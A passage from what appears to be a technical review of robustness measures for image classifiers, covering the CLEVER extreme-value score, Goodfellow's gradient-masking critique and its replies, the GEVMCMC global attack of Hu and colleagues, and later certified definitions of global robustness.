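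Underestimating $L$ is dangerous because it makes the radius too large, whereas overestimating it only makes the score too cautious. If the estimate is 4 but the true constant is 8, the score is 0.5 but the guaranteed radius is only 0.25, so there could be an adversarial input at distance 0.3. The largest gradient in a sample can never exceed the true maximum, so using it directly as $L$ tends to make the radius too large. CLEVER fits a tail to correct this underestimate.

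### The algorithm and its predecessor

Wood and Zhang published the underlying estimator in 1996 for global optimisation. Their method draws pairs of points, computes the function's slope between the points in each pair, and keeps the steepest slope. After many repetitions, it fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the steepest slopes and takes the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proposes using the method on recorded data from a controlled system to estimate how sharply the next state can respond to the current state and action.

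CLEVER replaces the slopes between pairs with gradient norms at single points, which backpropagation computes directly:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball around the input, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 block maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood.
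4. Divide the margin by the fitted location, and cap the result at $R$.

Under the reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most $y$ is

$$\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{k}\right\}\quad\text{for } y<a.$$

This is the GEV distribution with $\xi=-1/k$. Its location $a$ is the endpoint, unlike the GEV location $\mu$, which lies among the maxima.

Using gradients instead of slopes matters a great deal in high dimensions. The direction from one random point to another is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope between them is only a small fraction of the gradient's length. If the gradient barely changes across the ball, the steepest of about a thousand such slopes is roughly $3.1/\sqrt d$ of that length. A radius computed from that slope would be about 9 times too large for MNIST's 784 dimensions and 18 times too large for CIFAR's 3,072. When Weng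 and colleagues ran the slope method for comparison on their plain convolutional networks, using Euclidean distance and the second most probable class as the target, its average scores were 8 times CLEVER's on MNIST and 18 times CLEVER's on CIFAR.

High dimension also causes a problem for CLEVER, because nearly all uniform draws from a high-dimensional ball land close to its surface. The ball in these experiments had a radius of 5, but an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on the same networks needed average Euclidean changes of only about 0.15 to 2.6. In effect, the score uses gradients measured much farther from the image than the adversarial inputs it is meant to rule out.

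The argument for using a reverse Weibull distribution also has a gap. Weng and colleagues reasoned that because the gradient norm is bounded, the limit distribution of its maximum must have a finite endpoint. But some bounded distributions have a Gumbel limit, which has no finite endpoint. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant on each linear piece, so its norm takes only finitely many values. They proved this for one hidden layer. With enough draws per block, nearly every block maximum would equal the largest of these values, so the maxima would not follow a reverse Weibull distribution. Large networks have so many pieces that a feasible sample may look continuous, but the fit is then an empirical approximation that the theorem doesn't justify.

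### Scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested 11 networks. Four classified MNIST digits and four classified CIFAR photographs. Each group of four consisted of a small network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two copies of the convolutional network with defences added. The other three were the large ImageNet classifiers Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet. For comparison, they ran two gradient attacks, I-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, on the same images with the same target classes. They used 500 images per network for MNIST and CIFAR and 100 per network for ImageNet, and tried three targets for each image: the second most likely class, a random class and the least likely class.

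The following averages are for random targets and Euclidean distance. The last column gives the share of images for which a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not reject the reverse Weibull fit at the 5 per cent level. The test measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions.

| Network | Change found by Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER score | Fits not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
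| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 99.2% |
| MNIST, with bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 96.8% |
| CIFAR, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 100% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 100% |

In most cases the score was smaller than the change the attack had found, as a lower bound should be. But in 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target, the average Euclidean score was above the average change found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, so at least some of those images had adversarial inputs inside the supposedly safe radius. The clearest case is the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, a defence that limits how large each unit's output can become. The defence doubled the average score for random targets, but the attack succeeded with slightly smaller changes than on the undefended network.

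The results for individual ImageNet images are similar. On Inception-v3, the Euclidean score exceeded the change found by the Carlini-Wagner attack for 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the target, compared with at most 4 per cent on the other two networks. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was usually small. When they limited the largest change to any pixel instead, none of the ImageNet scores exceeded an attack's result, but the scores were far less informative. For Inception-v3 with random targets, the average score was 0.002 and the better attack needed 0.012. They suggested that such a gap may mean there is a stronger attack that nobody has found. The bound can also be loose, because the steepest slope in the ball may not lie on the way to the other class.

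On a single graphics card, one batch of gradients took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so a full run of 500 batches on Inception-v3 took about 74 minutes for one image and one target. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score. The exception was again the bounded-ReLU network for MNIST, whose score kept changing as they added batches.

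### Why a good fit does not validate the endpoint

Weng and colleagues took the high pass rates as evidence that the fitted location was a good estimate of the Lipschitz constant. But up to a quarter of the scores for Inception-v3 were too high, even though every fit for that network passed.

The test compares distributions over the range of the data, and the endpoint lies beyond that range. Two GEV distributions with the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but with $\xi=-0.1$ and $\xi=-0.05$, have endpoints $10\sigma$ and $20\sigma$ above $\mu$, yet their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than about 1.3 percentage points. With 500 maxima, the test rejects a distribution only when the largest gap exceeds about 6 points. If the data came from one of these distributions, the test would therefore almost always accept the other.

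The test was also more lenient than its 5 per cent level suggests. It would reject a correct distribution fixed in advance for about one image in twenty. For several networks it rejected none, because the distribution's three parameters had been fitted to the same maxima used in the test, which made the two match more closely.

### Comparison with exact constants

For small ReLU networks, researchers can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly and measure CLEVER's error directly. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) introduces LipMIP, which turns the calculation into an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. The paper compares several methods on networks with 784 inputs that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and on networks with 10 inputs trained on synthetic data.

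| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound on L | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact value | 0% | 69 s | 0% |
| LipLP | Upper bound on L | +39% | 0.2 s | +362% |
| FastLip | Upper bound on L | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound on L | +114% | 21 s | +39% |

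For the digits, CLEVER closed only about an eighth of the gap between the largest sampled gradient and the true constant. Some of that gain may come from extra sampling rather than the fitted tail, since CLEVER ran about sixty times as long and probably drew more points. An estimate of $L$ that is 37 per cent too low makes the radius 59 per cent too large. With 10 inputs, the fit moved the estimate much further and overshot, which is the safer error because it makes the radius too small. The upper bounds on $L$ all give valid radii, and LipLP computed an upper bound for the digits in about a hundredth of CLEVER's time.

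*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) also compared CLEVER's estimates with the true constant, which it enclosed using interval arithmetic. On networks with a single input, CLEVER was about 1 per cent too low on average, but at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 hidden units, it gave an estimate of about 127 when the true constant was 2.45. No sampled gradient could have exceeded 2.45, so the excess came entirely from the fitted tail. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and an allowed change of only 0.001, CLEVER was accurate to better than one part in a million, presumably because the gradient hardly varies over so small a region, which leaves almost nothing to extrapolate. The error therefore doesn't depend on the input dimension alone.

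### Goodfellow's objection

Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, replied to CLEVER within months in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). He argued that the score shares the main weakness of attack-based measurements, which is gradient masking. Attacks that follow gradients can fail when a model's gradients are useless, for example because they are zero almost everywhere, even though the model is easy to fool. CLEVER also relies on gradients, so masking can make it overestimate the perturbation needed to fool the model. Goodfellow added that CLEVER only estimates a bound and so doesn't guarantee one.

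His construction starts with a vulnerable network $f$ and puts a staircase function in front of it:

$$F(x)=f(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

With $c=255$, the staircase rounds each pixel to 8-bit precision, which hardly affects the network's answers. But $h$ is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly drawn point is almost surely zero. The estimate of $L$ is then zero, and the network gets the highest possible score, $R$, even though it is as easy to fool as before.

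CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, and as the ramps narrow, the chance that a fixed number of samples lands on one approaches zero. With 512,000 samples of 784 pixels each, the ramps would have to take up less than about one part in 400 million of each step for the expected number of pixels on a ramp to be below one. At 32-bit precision, most ramps that narrow would fall between adjacent representable numbers. The plain staircase is therefore the practical threat, and the ramp version matters mainly as a proof that CLEVER's estimate can fail even when the theory's assumptions hold.

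Goodfellow also pointed out that every function on a digital computer is either constant or changes in jumps, because of rounding. Inside a network, sigmoid units can saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER does not flag this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate failed.

Gradients can also vanish without deliberate masking. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) reports that non-uniform sampling helps most when gradients vanish in some parts of the region and vary widely in others, which is common in deep and wide networks. Such sampling is more likely than uniform sampling to find the steep parts, but it may still miss them.

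### The replies and the second-order score

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know what each layer does. Automatic differentiation computes gradients from each layer's derivative formula, not by comparing outputs at neighbouring inputs, so ordinary rounding does not make every gradient zero. This answers Goodfellow's general point about digital computers. Weng and colleagues added that CLEVER avoids saturation in the output layer by using logits. Using logits does not prevent saturation deeper in the network.

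For layers like the staircase, Weng and colleagues borrowed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which had used it to break defences that rely on masked gradients. The network processes the input through the real layer $h$, but backpropagation treats $h$ as if it passed its input through unchanged. They tried this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with two transformations that mask gradients. The masking no longer raised the score, which for random targets averaged 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with colours reduced from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 with JPEG compression.

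The stand-in removes the false signal of robustness when the user knows about the masking layer and has a reasonable substitute for it, but it doesn't restore the bound. Reducing a pixel to 3 bits maps the value 95 to 64 and the value 96 to 96, so a change of one level at the input can become a change of 32 levels inside the network. With the stand-in, the score is computed as if the change were still one level, so the true safe radius of the complete system can be much smaller than the score.

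The same paper also introduced a second-order score for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the gradient at the input itself, which needs no estimation, and bounds how fast the gradient can change nearby. If $\gamma$ is the margin, $\beta$ the norm of the gradient at $x_0$, and $H$ the largest curvature in the ball, then

$$g(x_0+\delta)\ge \gamma-\beta\|\delta\|-\tfrac12H\|\delta\|^2,$$

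which stays non-negative up to a radius of

$$\frac{-\beta+\sqrt{\beta^2+2H\gamma}}{H}.$$

In the earlier example with a margin of 2, suppose the gradient at the input has length 3 and the curvature never exceeds 2. The guaranteed radius then rises from 0.5 to 0.56, provided the ball is at least that large. On a seven-layer CIFAR network, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82 per cent of images when the target was the second most probable class, but for only 24 per cent when the target was random. All the average scores were below the size of the changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

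The second-order formula can give a tighter bound, but $H$ is also the maximum of an unknown function over a high-dimensional ball, and the method still estimates it by fitting a tail to random draws. A staircase function has no curvature between its jumps either, so masking can mislead this score in the same way. Weng and colleagues concluded that their extensions remedied Goodfellow's concerns. The extensions do address known masking layers, but his central objection, that the score is only an estimate, applies to both versions.

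### CLEVER beside certified bounds

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists CLEVER among methods with statistical guarantees and, following Goodfellow, describes it as having a soundness problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also describes extreme-value methods as lacking formal certificates, though scalable and often tight in practice. LipSDP and LipMIP offer much stronger guarantees but require much more computation. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, so no exact method is likely to be fast on every large network.

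CLEVER is therefore most useful for rough comparisons between networks too large for certified methods, though the bounded-ReLU result is a reason for caution even there. It samples points only to measure gradients, and it outputs a radius rather than an adversarial input. A successful attack inside that radius refutes the score for that image, but no number of failed attacks can confirm it. Hu and colleagues' GEVMCMC, published a year later, produced inputs whose losses could be measured directly.

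## 2019: a Markov chain guided by a fitted distribution of the largest losses

A CLEVER score describes the region around one image, and ordinary attacks such as PGD also search around one image. Hu and colleagues at Texas A&M University wanted to test a network over its whole input space, including regions where nobody has collected or labelled images. They defined an attack problem to do this and wrote gradient attacks to solve it. Because gradient attacks can stop at local maxima, they also proposed GEVMCMC, a Markov chain that uses a fitted GEV distribution to accept or reject candidates.

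### Pairs of inputs without correct labels

Hu and colleagues call an attack around one labelled image a local attack. Their global problem needs neither the image nor the label. For a classifier $F$ on an input space $\Omega$, the attacker looks for any two inputs with

$$x_1,x_2\in\Omega,\qquad \|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad F(x_1)\neq F(x_2).$$

They call such inputs a global adversarial pair. If two images look the same and the model labels them differently, at least one label must be wrong, so the search doesn't need to be given the correct label. It maximises a loss $L_f(x_1,x_2)$ that depends on the model's outputs for both inputs. The same formulation works for models that predict a number, where a large loss between two close inputs reveals an unstable region.

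Hu and colleagues do not name the loss function. In their gradient attacks, the model's prediction for one image serves as the label for the other, which suggests cross-entropy:

$$L_f(x_1,x_2)=-\ln p_{F(x_2)}(x_1),$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ at input $x$. The loss is then large when the model, shown $x_1$, considers the class it predicts for $x_2$ very unlikely. The interpretations of loss values in the rest of this section assume this form.

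### The alternating gradient attack

The gradient attacks move one image of the pair at a time. The main version, global PGD or G-PGD, repeats four steps:

1. Add random noise of up to ε per pixel to $x_1$, and pull the result back to within ε of $x_2$.
2. Run PGD on $x_1$ for 30 steps of size ε/10, with the model's prediction for $x_2$ as the label to move away from.
3. Hold the new $x_1$ fixed and treat $x_2$ in the same way.
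4. Record the pair.

The two images stay within ε of each other, but no constraint keeps them near their starting points. Each image can move by up to 2ε per pixel in a round. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a few rounds could in principle turn any image into any other.

Two simpler versions use older attacks in place of PGD. G-IFGSM, based on the iterative fast gradient sign method, leaves out the random noise. G-FGSM also replaces the 30 small steps with a single step of size ε, so it needs a thirtieth as many gradient computations.

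### GEVMCMC step by step

GEVMCMC starts from a pair found by G-PGD and then continues as a random walk over pairs. Its settings are the number of warm-up rounds, the block size $B$, and the number $k$ of past losses used for the fit. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run G-PGD for the warm-up rounds and record the pairs and their losses.
2. Draw $B$ candidate pairs independently from a proposal distribution $q$ that depends on the current pair.
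3. Keep only the candidate with the largest loss.
4. Take the $k$ largest losses in the history, including those from the current block, and fit the GEV parameters μ, σ and ξ to them by maximum likelihood.
5. Accept the candidate with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(L_{\text{new}})}{p(L_{\text{old}})}\cdot\frac{q(\text{old}\mid\text{new})}{q(\text{new}\mid\text{old})}\right\},$$
where $p$ is the fitted GEV density.
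6. If the candidate fails, keep the current pair and record it again. Then return to step 2.

Hu and colleagues motivate the method with the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem. If the largest loss in a block of random pairs follows a GEV distribution, sampling from that distribution should produce many pairs with large losses, and the randomness should help the search leave local maxima. They use MCMC because they cannot directly draw a pair with a prescribed loss. The method needs a warm-up because the first fit requires some large losses.

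The acceptance formula comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, but the candidate is the best of $B$ draws instead of a single draw, and the target changes whenever the fit changes. Hu and colleagues state that the chain converges to the GEV distribution, but they don't prove or test this for the modified algorithm.

### How the chain proposes a new pair

The proposal describes a pair by its centre $x_c$ and a difference vector Δ, with $x_1=x_c+\Delta$ and $x_2=x_c-\Delta$. It draws the two parts separately, and both draws use the gradient of the loss with respect to the centre, scaled to length 1:

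$$g=\frac{\nabla_{x_c}L_f(x_c+\Delta,\,x_c-\Delta)}{\left\|\nabla_{x_c}L_f(x_c+\Delta,\,x_c-\Delta)\right\|}.$$

The new centre comes from a normal distribution around the old one, stretched along the gradient:

$$x_c^{\text{new}}\sim\mathcal N\left(x_c,\;\lambda_0^2 I+(\lambda_m^2-\lambda_0^2)\,gg^{\mathsf T}\right).$$

The standard deviation is $\lambda_m$ in the direction of $g$ and the smaller $\lambda_0$ in every perpendicular direction. For the difference, the algorithm chooses a sign for each pixel independently:

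$$\Delta_i=\begin{cases}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}(g_i)&\text{with probability }p_B,\\[2pt]-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\operatorname{sign}(g_i)&\text{with probability }1-p_B.\end{cases}$$

Since $x_1-x_2=2\Delta$, the two images in every proposed pair differ by exactly ε in every pixel.

The gradient influences the difference vector much more than it influences the centre. With $p_B=0.95$, the value used for MNIST, about 39 of the vector's 784 signs go against the gradient. To a first approximation, such a vector raises the loss by 90 per cent as much as a full gradient-sign step would, so each candidate contains a slightly noisy one-step attack. The centre moves mostly at random. On MNIST, its standard deviation is four times larger along the gradient than in any other direction, but there are 783 other directions, so only about 2 per cent of the squared length of a typical move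 lies along the gradient, and the share is similar for CIFAR10. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the centre moves down the slope as often as up, and only the choice of the best candidate favours upward moves.

Using the centre's gradient to choose the difference Δ works only for some loss functions. If $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$, moving the centre changes the loss at a rate of $\nabla_1+\nabla_2$, whereas changing Δ changes it at a rate of $\nabla_1-\nabla_2$. The two rates agree if $\nabla_2$ is zero, as it is almost everywhere when the prediction for $x_2$ serves as a fixed label. For a loss based on the squared distance between the two outputs, a locally linear network would give $\nabla_1=-\nabla_2$, so the centre's gradient would vanish and could not be used to choose Δ.

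### The experiments

Hu and colleagues tested four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR10. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and one adversarially, which means adding attacked images to the training data. They generated these images with a 30-step local PGD attack and gave them the same weight as the ordinary data.

A network trained only on digits has no correct class for random noise, so the researchers added an eleventh class, called "meaningless", with noise images as its training examples.

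| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | VGG16 |
| Accuracy without adversarial training | 99.43% | 94.25% |
| Noise images added to the training data | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Largest difference per pixel, ε | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Warm-up rounds of G-PGD | 10 | 30 |
| Later rounds of the Markov chain | 90 | 70 |
| λₘ and λ₀ | 0.12 and 0.03 | 0.024 and 0.003 |
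| p_B | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The limit for CIFAR10, 0.005, is very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, whereas Mądry and colleagues allowed 8 steps in their CIFAR10 experiments.

Each global attack ran for 100 rounds from each of 100 test images and each of 100 noise images, so each set of images produced 10,000 pairs per attack. Hu and colleagues formed each starting pair by copying the image and adding slight noise to the copy. The attack rate is the share of the 10,000 pairs whose two images the model labels differently. These pairs are far from independent, because successive pairs from the same start resemble each other and GEVMCMC records the current pair again whenever it rejects a new one.

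The block size was 59 throughout. Hu and colleagues do not explain the choice, but 59 is the smallest number of independent draws with at least a 95 per cent chance of including one from the top 5 per cent of their distribution. The chance that all $B$ draws miss the top 5 per cent is $0.95^B$, which is 5.1 per cent for 58 draws and 4.8 per cent for 59. Engineers use the same number in safety simulations of nuclear reactors. The guarantee applies only to the proposal distribution around the current pair, not to the whole input space, where the pairs with the largest losses may be far from the current one.

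### What the attacks found

Adversarial training made local attacks much less successful but hardly affected the success rates of global attacks. On MNIST test images, it reduced the success rate of local PGD from 29.59 to 3.88 per cent. Against the adversarially trained network, G-PGD still succeeded 99.50 per cent of the time and GEVMCMC 99.38 per cent. On CIFAR10, the local rate fell from 43.92 to 21.19 per cent, while both global attacks stayed above 98 per cent. Hu and colleagues concluded that training on local adversarial examples gives little or no defence against global attacks.

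The next table compares the losses that GEVMCMC and the gradient attacks found. The fifth column gives the largest loss that any of the three global gradient attacks found. The last column gives the number of starts, out of 100, for which GEVMCMC's final pair had a larger loss than G-PGD's.

| Network | Start | Average loss, G-PGD | Average loss, GEVMCMC | Largest loss, gradient attacks | Largest loss, GEVMCMC | Wins over G-PGD |
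|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Test image | 10.18 | 14.91 | 23.40 | 24.93 | 97 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Noise | 6.58 | 12.67 | 20.04 | 19.98 | 100 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | Test image | 8.61 | 9.91 | 18.08 | 18.28 | 80 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | Noise | 12.07 | 12.04 | 19.59 | 18.06 | 67 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | Test image | 11.30 | 8.94 | 13.55 | 13.18 | 12 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | Noise | 6.70 | 7.18 | 11.10 | 11.02 | 73 |
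| CIFAR10, adversarially trained | Test image | 4.77 | 5.47 | 10.54 | 10.89 | 74 |
| CIFAR10, adversarially trained | Noise | 3.03 | 3.67 | 6.99 | 6.66 | 90 |

GEVMCMC had the highest average loss of the global attacks in six of the eight settings, and in seven its final pairs beat G-PGD's from most starts. Its advantage was greatest on the ordinary MNIST network. The exception was the ordinary CIFAR10 network, where GEVMCMC won from only 12 of the 100 test images. Two equally good methods would usually each win from between 40 and 60 of 100 starts, so chance does not explain these results.

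GEVMCMC did less well on the largest loss found, which matters more than the average when searching for worst-case inputs. In five of the eight settings, one of the gradient attacks found a larger loss than GEVMCMC did. However, each maximum comes from a single pair and could easily change if the experiment were repeated. On the adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, local PGD reached 11.03, slightly more than any global attack. This comparison is only rough, because local PGD had 10,000 test images to start from instead of 100 and its loss used the correct labels.

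The other two measures don't show how good the best pair from each start was. One is an average over every round. The other compares only the final pairs, which puts GEVMCMC at a disadvantage because a chain that sometimes accepts a lower loss may well have passed its best pair before the last round. Reporting the largest loss from each of the 100 starts would have been a fairer test.

### Whether the fitted tail helped

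Unlike G-PGD, GEVMCMC moves the pair's centre at random, keeps the best of 59 candidates, and uses a fitted GEV distribution to accept or reject. Hu and colleagues compared only the complete method with the gradient attacks. They did not run it without the GEV distribution, so the results cannot show which of these three differences produced the gains on MNIST.

It would have helped to compare the search with simpler versions that don't need a fitted tail. One version could always accept the best of the 59 candidates, and another could accept it only when the loss rises. A third could base acceptance on a fixed density, such as one proportional to $e^{L/T}$, where the temperature $T$ controls how readily the chain accepts lower losses. If any of these did as well on MNIST, the improvement would have come from the proposals and the choice among 59 candidates.

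Hu and colleagues don't report the chain's acceptance rate, which would also have been informative. If the chain accepted nearly every candidate, the GEV distribution had almost no influence on the search, and if it rejected nearly every candidate, the chain stayed close to the pair that G-PGD had found. The paper also omits the value of $k$, the fitted parameters, and any check of convergence. Its plots show the loss on MNIST rising quickly after the warm-up, so the chain can't have rejected nearly every candidate there, but they don't show how much of the rise came from the GEV distribution and how much from the proposals.

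On the ordinary CIFAR10 network, the acceptance rule may have made the results worse. The average of 8.94 includes the 30 warm-up rounds. If those rounds averaged 11.30, as G-PGD did over its full run, the chain's 70 rounds averaged only about 7.9. Unless G-PGD improved greatly after round 30, the chain must have moved to pairs with lower losses than those it started with, which a rule that accepted only increases would have prevented.

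The step size may also have contributed. On CIFAR10, the centre's random step in each round has a standard deviation of about 0.003 per pixel. Even if the chain accepted every move, 70 such steps would typically shift a pixel by only about 0.025, compared with about 0.28 for 90 rounds on MNIST. Apart from any steady drift along the gradient, the CIFAR10 chain therefore stayed close to the pair left by the warm-up, whereas G-PGD could move each pixel by up to 0.01 per round in a consistent direction.

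GEVMCMC and G-PGD need about the same amount of computation per round, so computing time does not explain the differences between them. G-PGD computes 60 gradients per round, and each gradient takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. GEVMCMC runs the network on the 118 images in its 59 pairs and computes two gradients for the proposals, one at the current pair and one at the best candidate. GEVMCMC can also process its candidates in parallel.

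G-FGSM, however, needs only two gradients per round and reached a higher average loss than G-PGD on the ordinary MNIST network: 10.78 versus 10.18 from test images, and 9.62 versus 6.58 from noise. With the same amount of computation, an attacker could run G-FGSM from 30 times as many starting images as G-PGD. Hu and colleagues did not compare the attacks using equal computation, although more starts might have closed much of the gap in the largest loss.

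### Pairs at the decision boundary

A high global attack rate is weak evidence of a defect, because every classifier that uses at least two labels has global adversarial pairs. If an image that the model labels 3 is gradually blended into one it labels 8, the label must change at some step. If each step changes every pixel by less than ε, the images just before and after the label changes form a global adversarial pair.

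An attacker who has two images with different labels can easily find such a pair. The attacker labels the image halfway between the two, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. When pixels run from 0 to 1, four halvings bring the ends within 0.0625 of each other, which is enough for the MNIST limit, and eight bring them within 0.004, which is enough for CIFAR10. This procedure uses no gradients and always succeeds, however well trained the network is, as long as the input space contains the line between the two original images.

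The labels in such a pair do not necessarily reveal a mistake either. An image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may have no correct label, and a person might also be unsure how to label it. The "meaningless" class creates similar boundaries between digits and noise. Some of the published pairs are more convincing as mistakes. For example, a person may recognise one MNIST pair that began as noise as an 8, but the network labels one image an 8 and the other meaningless. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often the final pairs were recognisable.

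The attack rates fit this explanation. GEVMCMC and G-PGD differ by at most 0.13 percentage points in all eight settings. Both begin with the same G-PGD rounds, and most of their few failures probably occur before the pair first reaches a boundary. On the ordinary CIFAR10 network, G-PGD failed on 1.67 per cent of its pairs from noise images, or fewer than two rounds per start. After adversarial training, it failed on 4.12 per cent, or about four rounds. On this reading, the rate mainly measures how quickly an attack reaches some boundary, and adversarial training slowed the attack.

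Hu and colleagues proposed the maximum loss as the measure of global robustness, and the size of the loss is a partial answer to the objection. With cross-entropy, a pair that barely crosses the boundary between two equally likely classes has a loss of only about 0.69. GEVMCMC's average loss on the ordinary MNIST network was 14.91, which means that the model gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million at $x_1$ to the class it predicts at $x_2$, so its output changes extremely fast between the two inputs.

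A pair with a known loss also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that CLEVER tries to estimate. With 11 classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 1/11. A loss of 14.91 therefore means that at $x_1$ the logit of the predicted class exceeds that of the class predicted at $x_2$ by at least $14.91-\ln 11\approx12.5$. At $x_2$ the order is reversed, so the margin between the two logits changes by at least 12.5 between the inputs. The inputs are at most 0.1 apart, measured by the largest change to any pixel, so the margin's Lipschitz constant under this measure is at least 125. Computing this bound requires two runs of the network and no fitted endpoint.

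Adversarial training had mixed effects on loss. On CIFAR10, it reduced G-PGD's average loss from 11.30 to 4.77 for test images and from 6.70 to 3.03 for noise. On MNIST, the average loss fell slightly for test images but rose from 6.58 to 12.07 for noise. The claim that local training gives little or no defence therefore holds for the attack rates but not for the losses on CIFAR10.

Losses are hard to compare between networks because they depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes no labels, and therefore no global adversarial pairs, but it makes the large losses about ten times larger. Two networks that make identical decisions could then end up on opposite sides of a fixed loss threshold. Part of the fall on CIFAR10 may just reflect a less confident network. The comparison between GEVMCMC and G-PGD on one network does not have this problem.

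Cross-entropy is also asymmetric in the two images. The loss is large only if the model assigns $x_1$ a very low probability of belonging to the class predicted for $x_2$, but the prediction for $x_2$ can itself be quite uncertain. A large loss can therefore come from an image that the model classifies confidently but that lies within ε of an ordinary, uncertain boundary.

### Definitions that allow for a boundary

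Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proposed a definition of global robustness that a useful classifier can satisfy. They added a class, ⊥, for inputs on which the model abstains. The model is globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary labels, so a pair that close may be labelled 3 and ⊥ but not 3 and 8. The model must therefore output ⊥ throughout a strip at least ε wide between any two ordinary classes.

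Their networks compute when to refuse. Let $y_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $K_i$ an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and $j$ the predicted class. The logit for refusing is

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\left\{y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\right\}.$$

If $y_j$ is larger than $y_\bot$, the label is constant throughout the ball of radius ε, by the same margin argument that underlies CLEVER. Using ε/2 in the formula is enough to protect pairs at distance ε. The midpoint between two such inputs lies within ε/2 of both. If neither input receives ⊥, the original network gives the midpoint the same label as both inputs, so their labels agree.

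The networks of Hu and colleagues learn their "meaningless" class from examples of noise, so it has ordinary boundaries with the digits and provides no strip of guaranteed width. The class ⊥ instead depends on a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constants. Leino and colleagues obtain the bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, and they train the network to keep the product small. On CIFAR10, the resulting network had a global constant between 11.0 and 15.8 for Euclidean distance.

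The guarantee reduces accuracy. For Euclidean changes of up to 36/255 on CIFAR10, the network classified 58.4 per cent of test images correctly with a certificate. Its accuracy without certification was 77.0 per cent, compared with 85.7 per cent for a similar network with standard training. A model could satisfy the definition by outputting ⊥ for every input, so any claim of global robustness has to include the model's accuracy.

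A second approach uses the model's confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as a violation only if the model assigns the two inputs different labels and is confident about at least one of them. A well-behaved network can avoid violations by becoming unsure near its decision boundaries. If the loss in the 2019 experiments was cross-entropy, most of the pairs with very large losses would probably count as violations at a moderate confidence threshold, since the model is usually confident about its label for $x_1$.

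Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that this condition can still be too strict for networks that seem secure. Their symmetric version applies only when the network is confident in both predictions, which suits systems that send uncertain cases to a person. A large cross-entropy loss does not prove a violation of this version, because the prediction for $x_2$ may be uncertain, so the pairs GEVMCMC finds would need a second check.

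These two papers can also prove that no violating pair exists, which an attack cannot do. The proof has to cover two runs of the network at once, which limits the method to small networks. The earlier technique reached 15 ReLU units, according to the 2026 paper, and the newer one handles up to 500 units in a wide network or six layers of 50. These networks are far smaller than the VGG16 network that Hu and colleagues attacked. Searches remain the practical option for large networks, and the quantity they maximise could easily include confidence in both labels.

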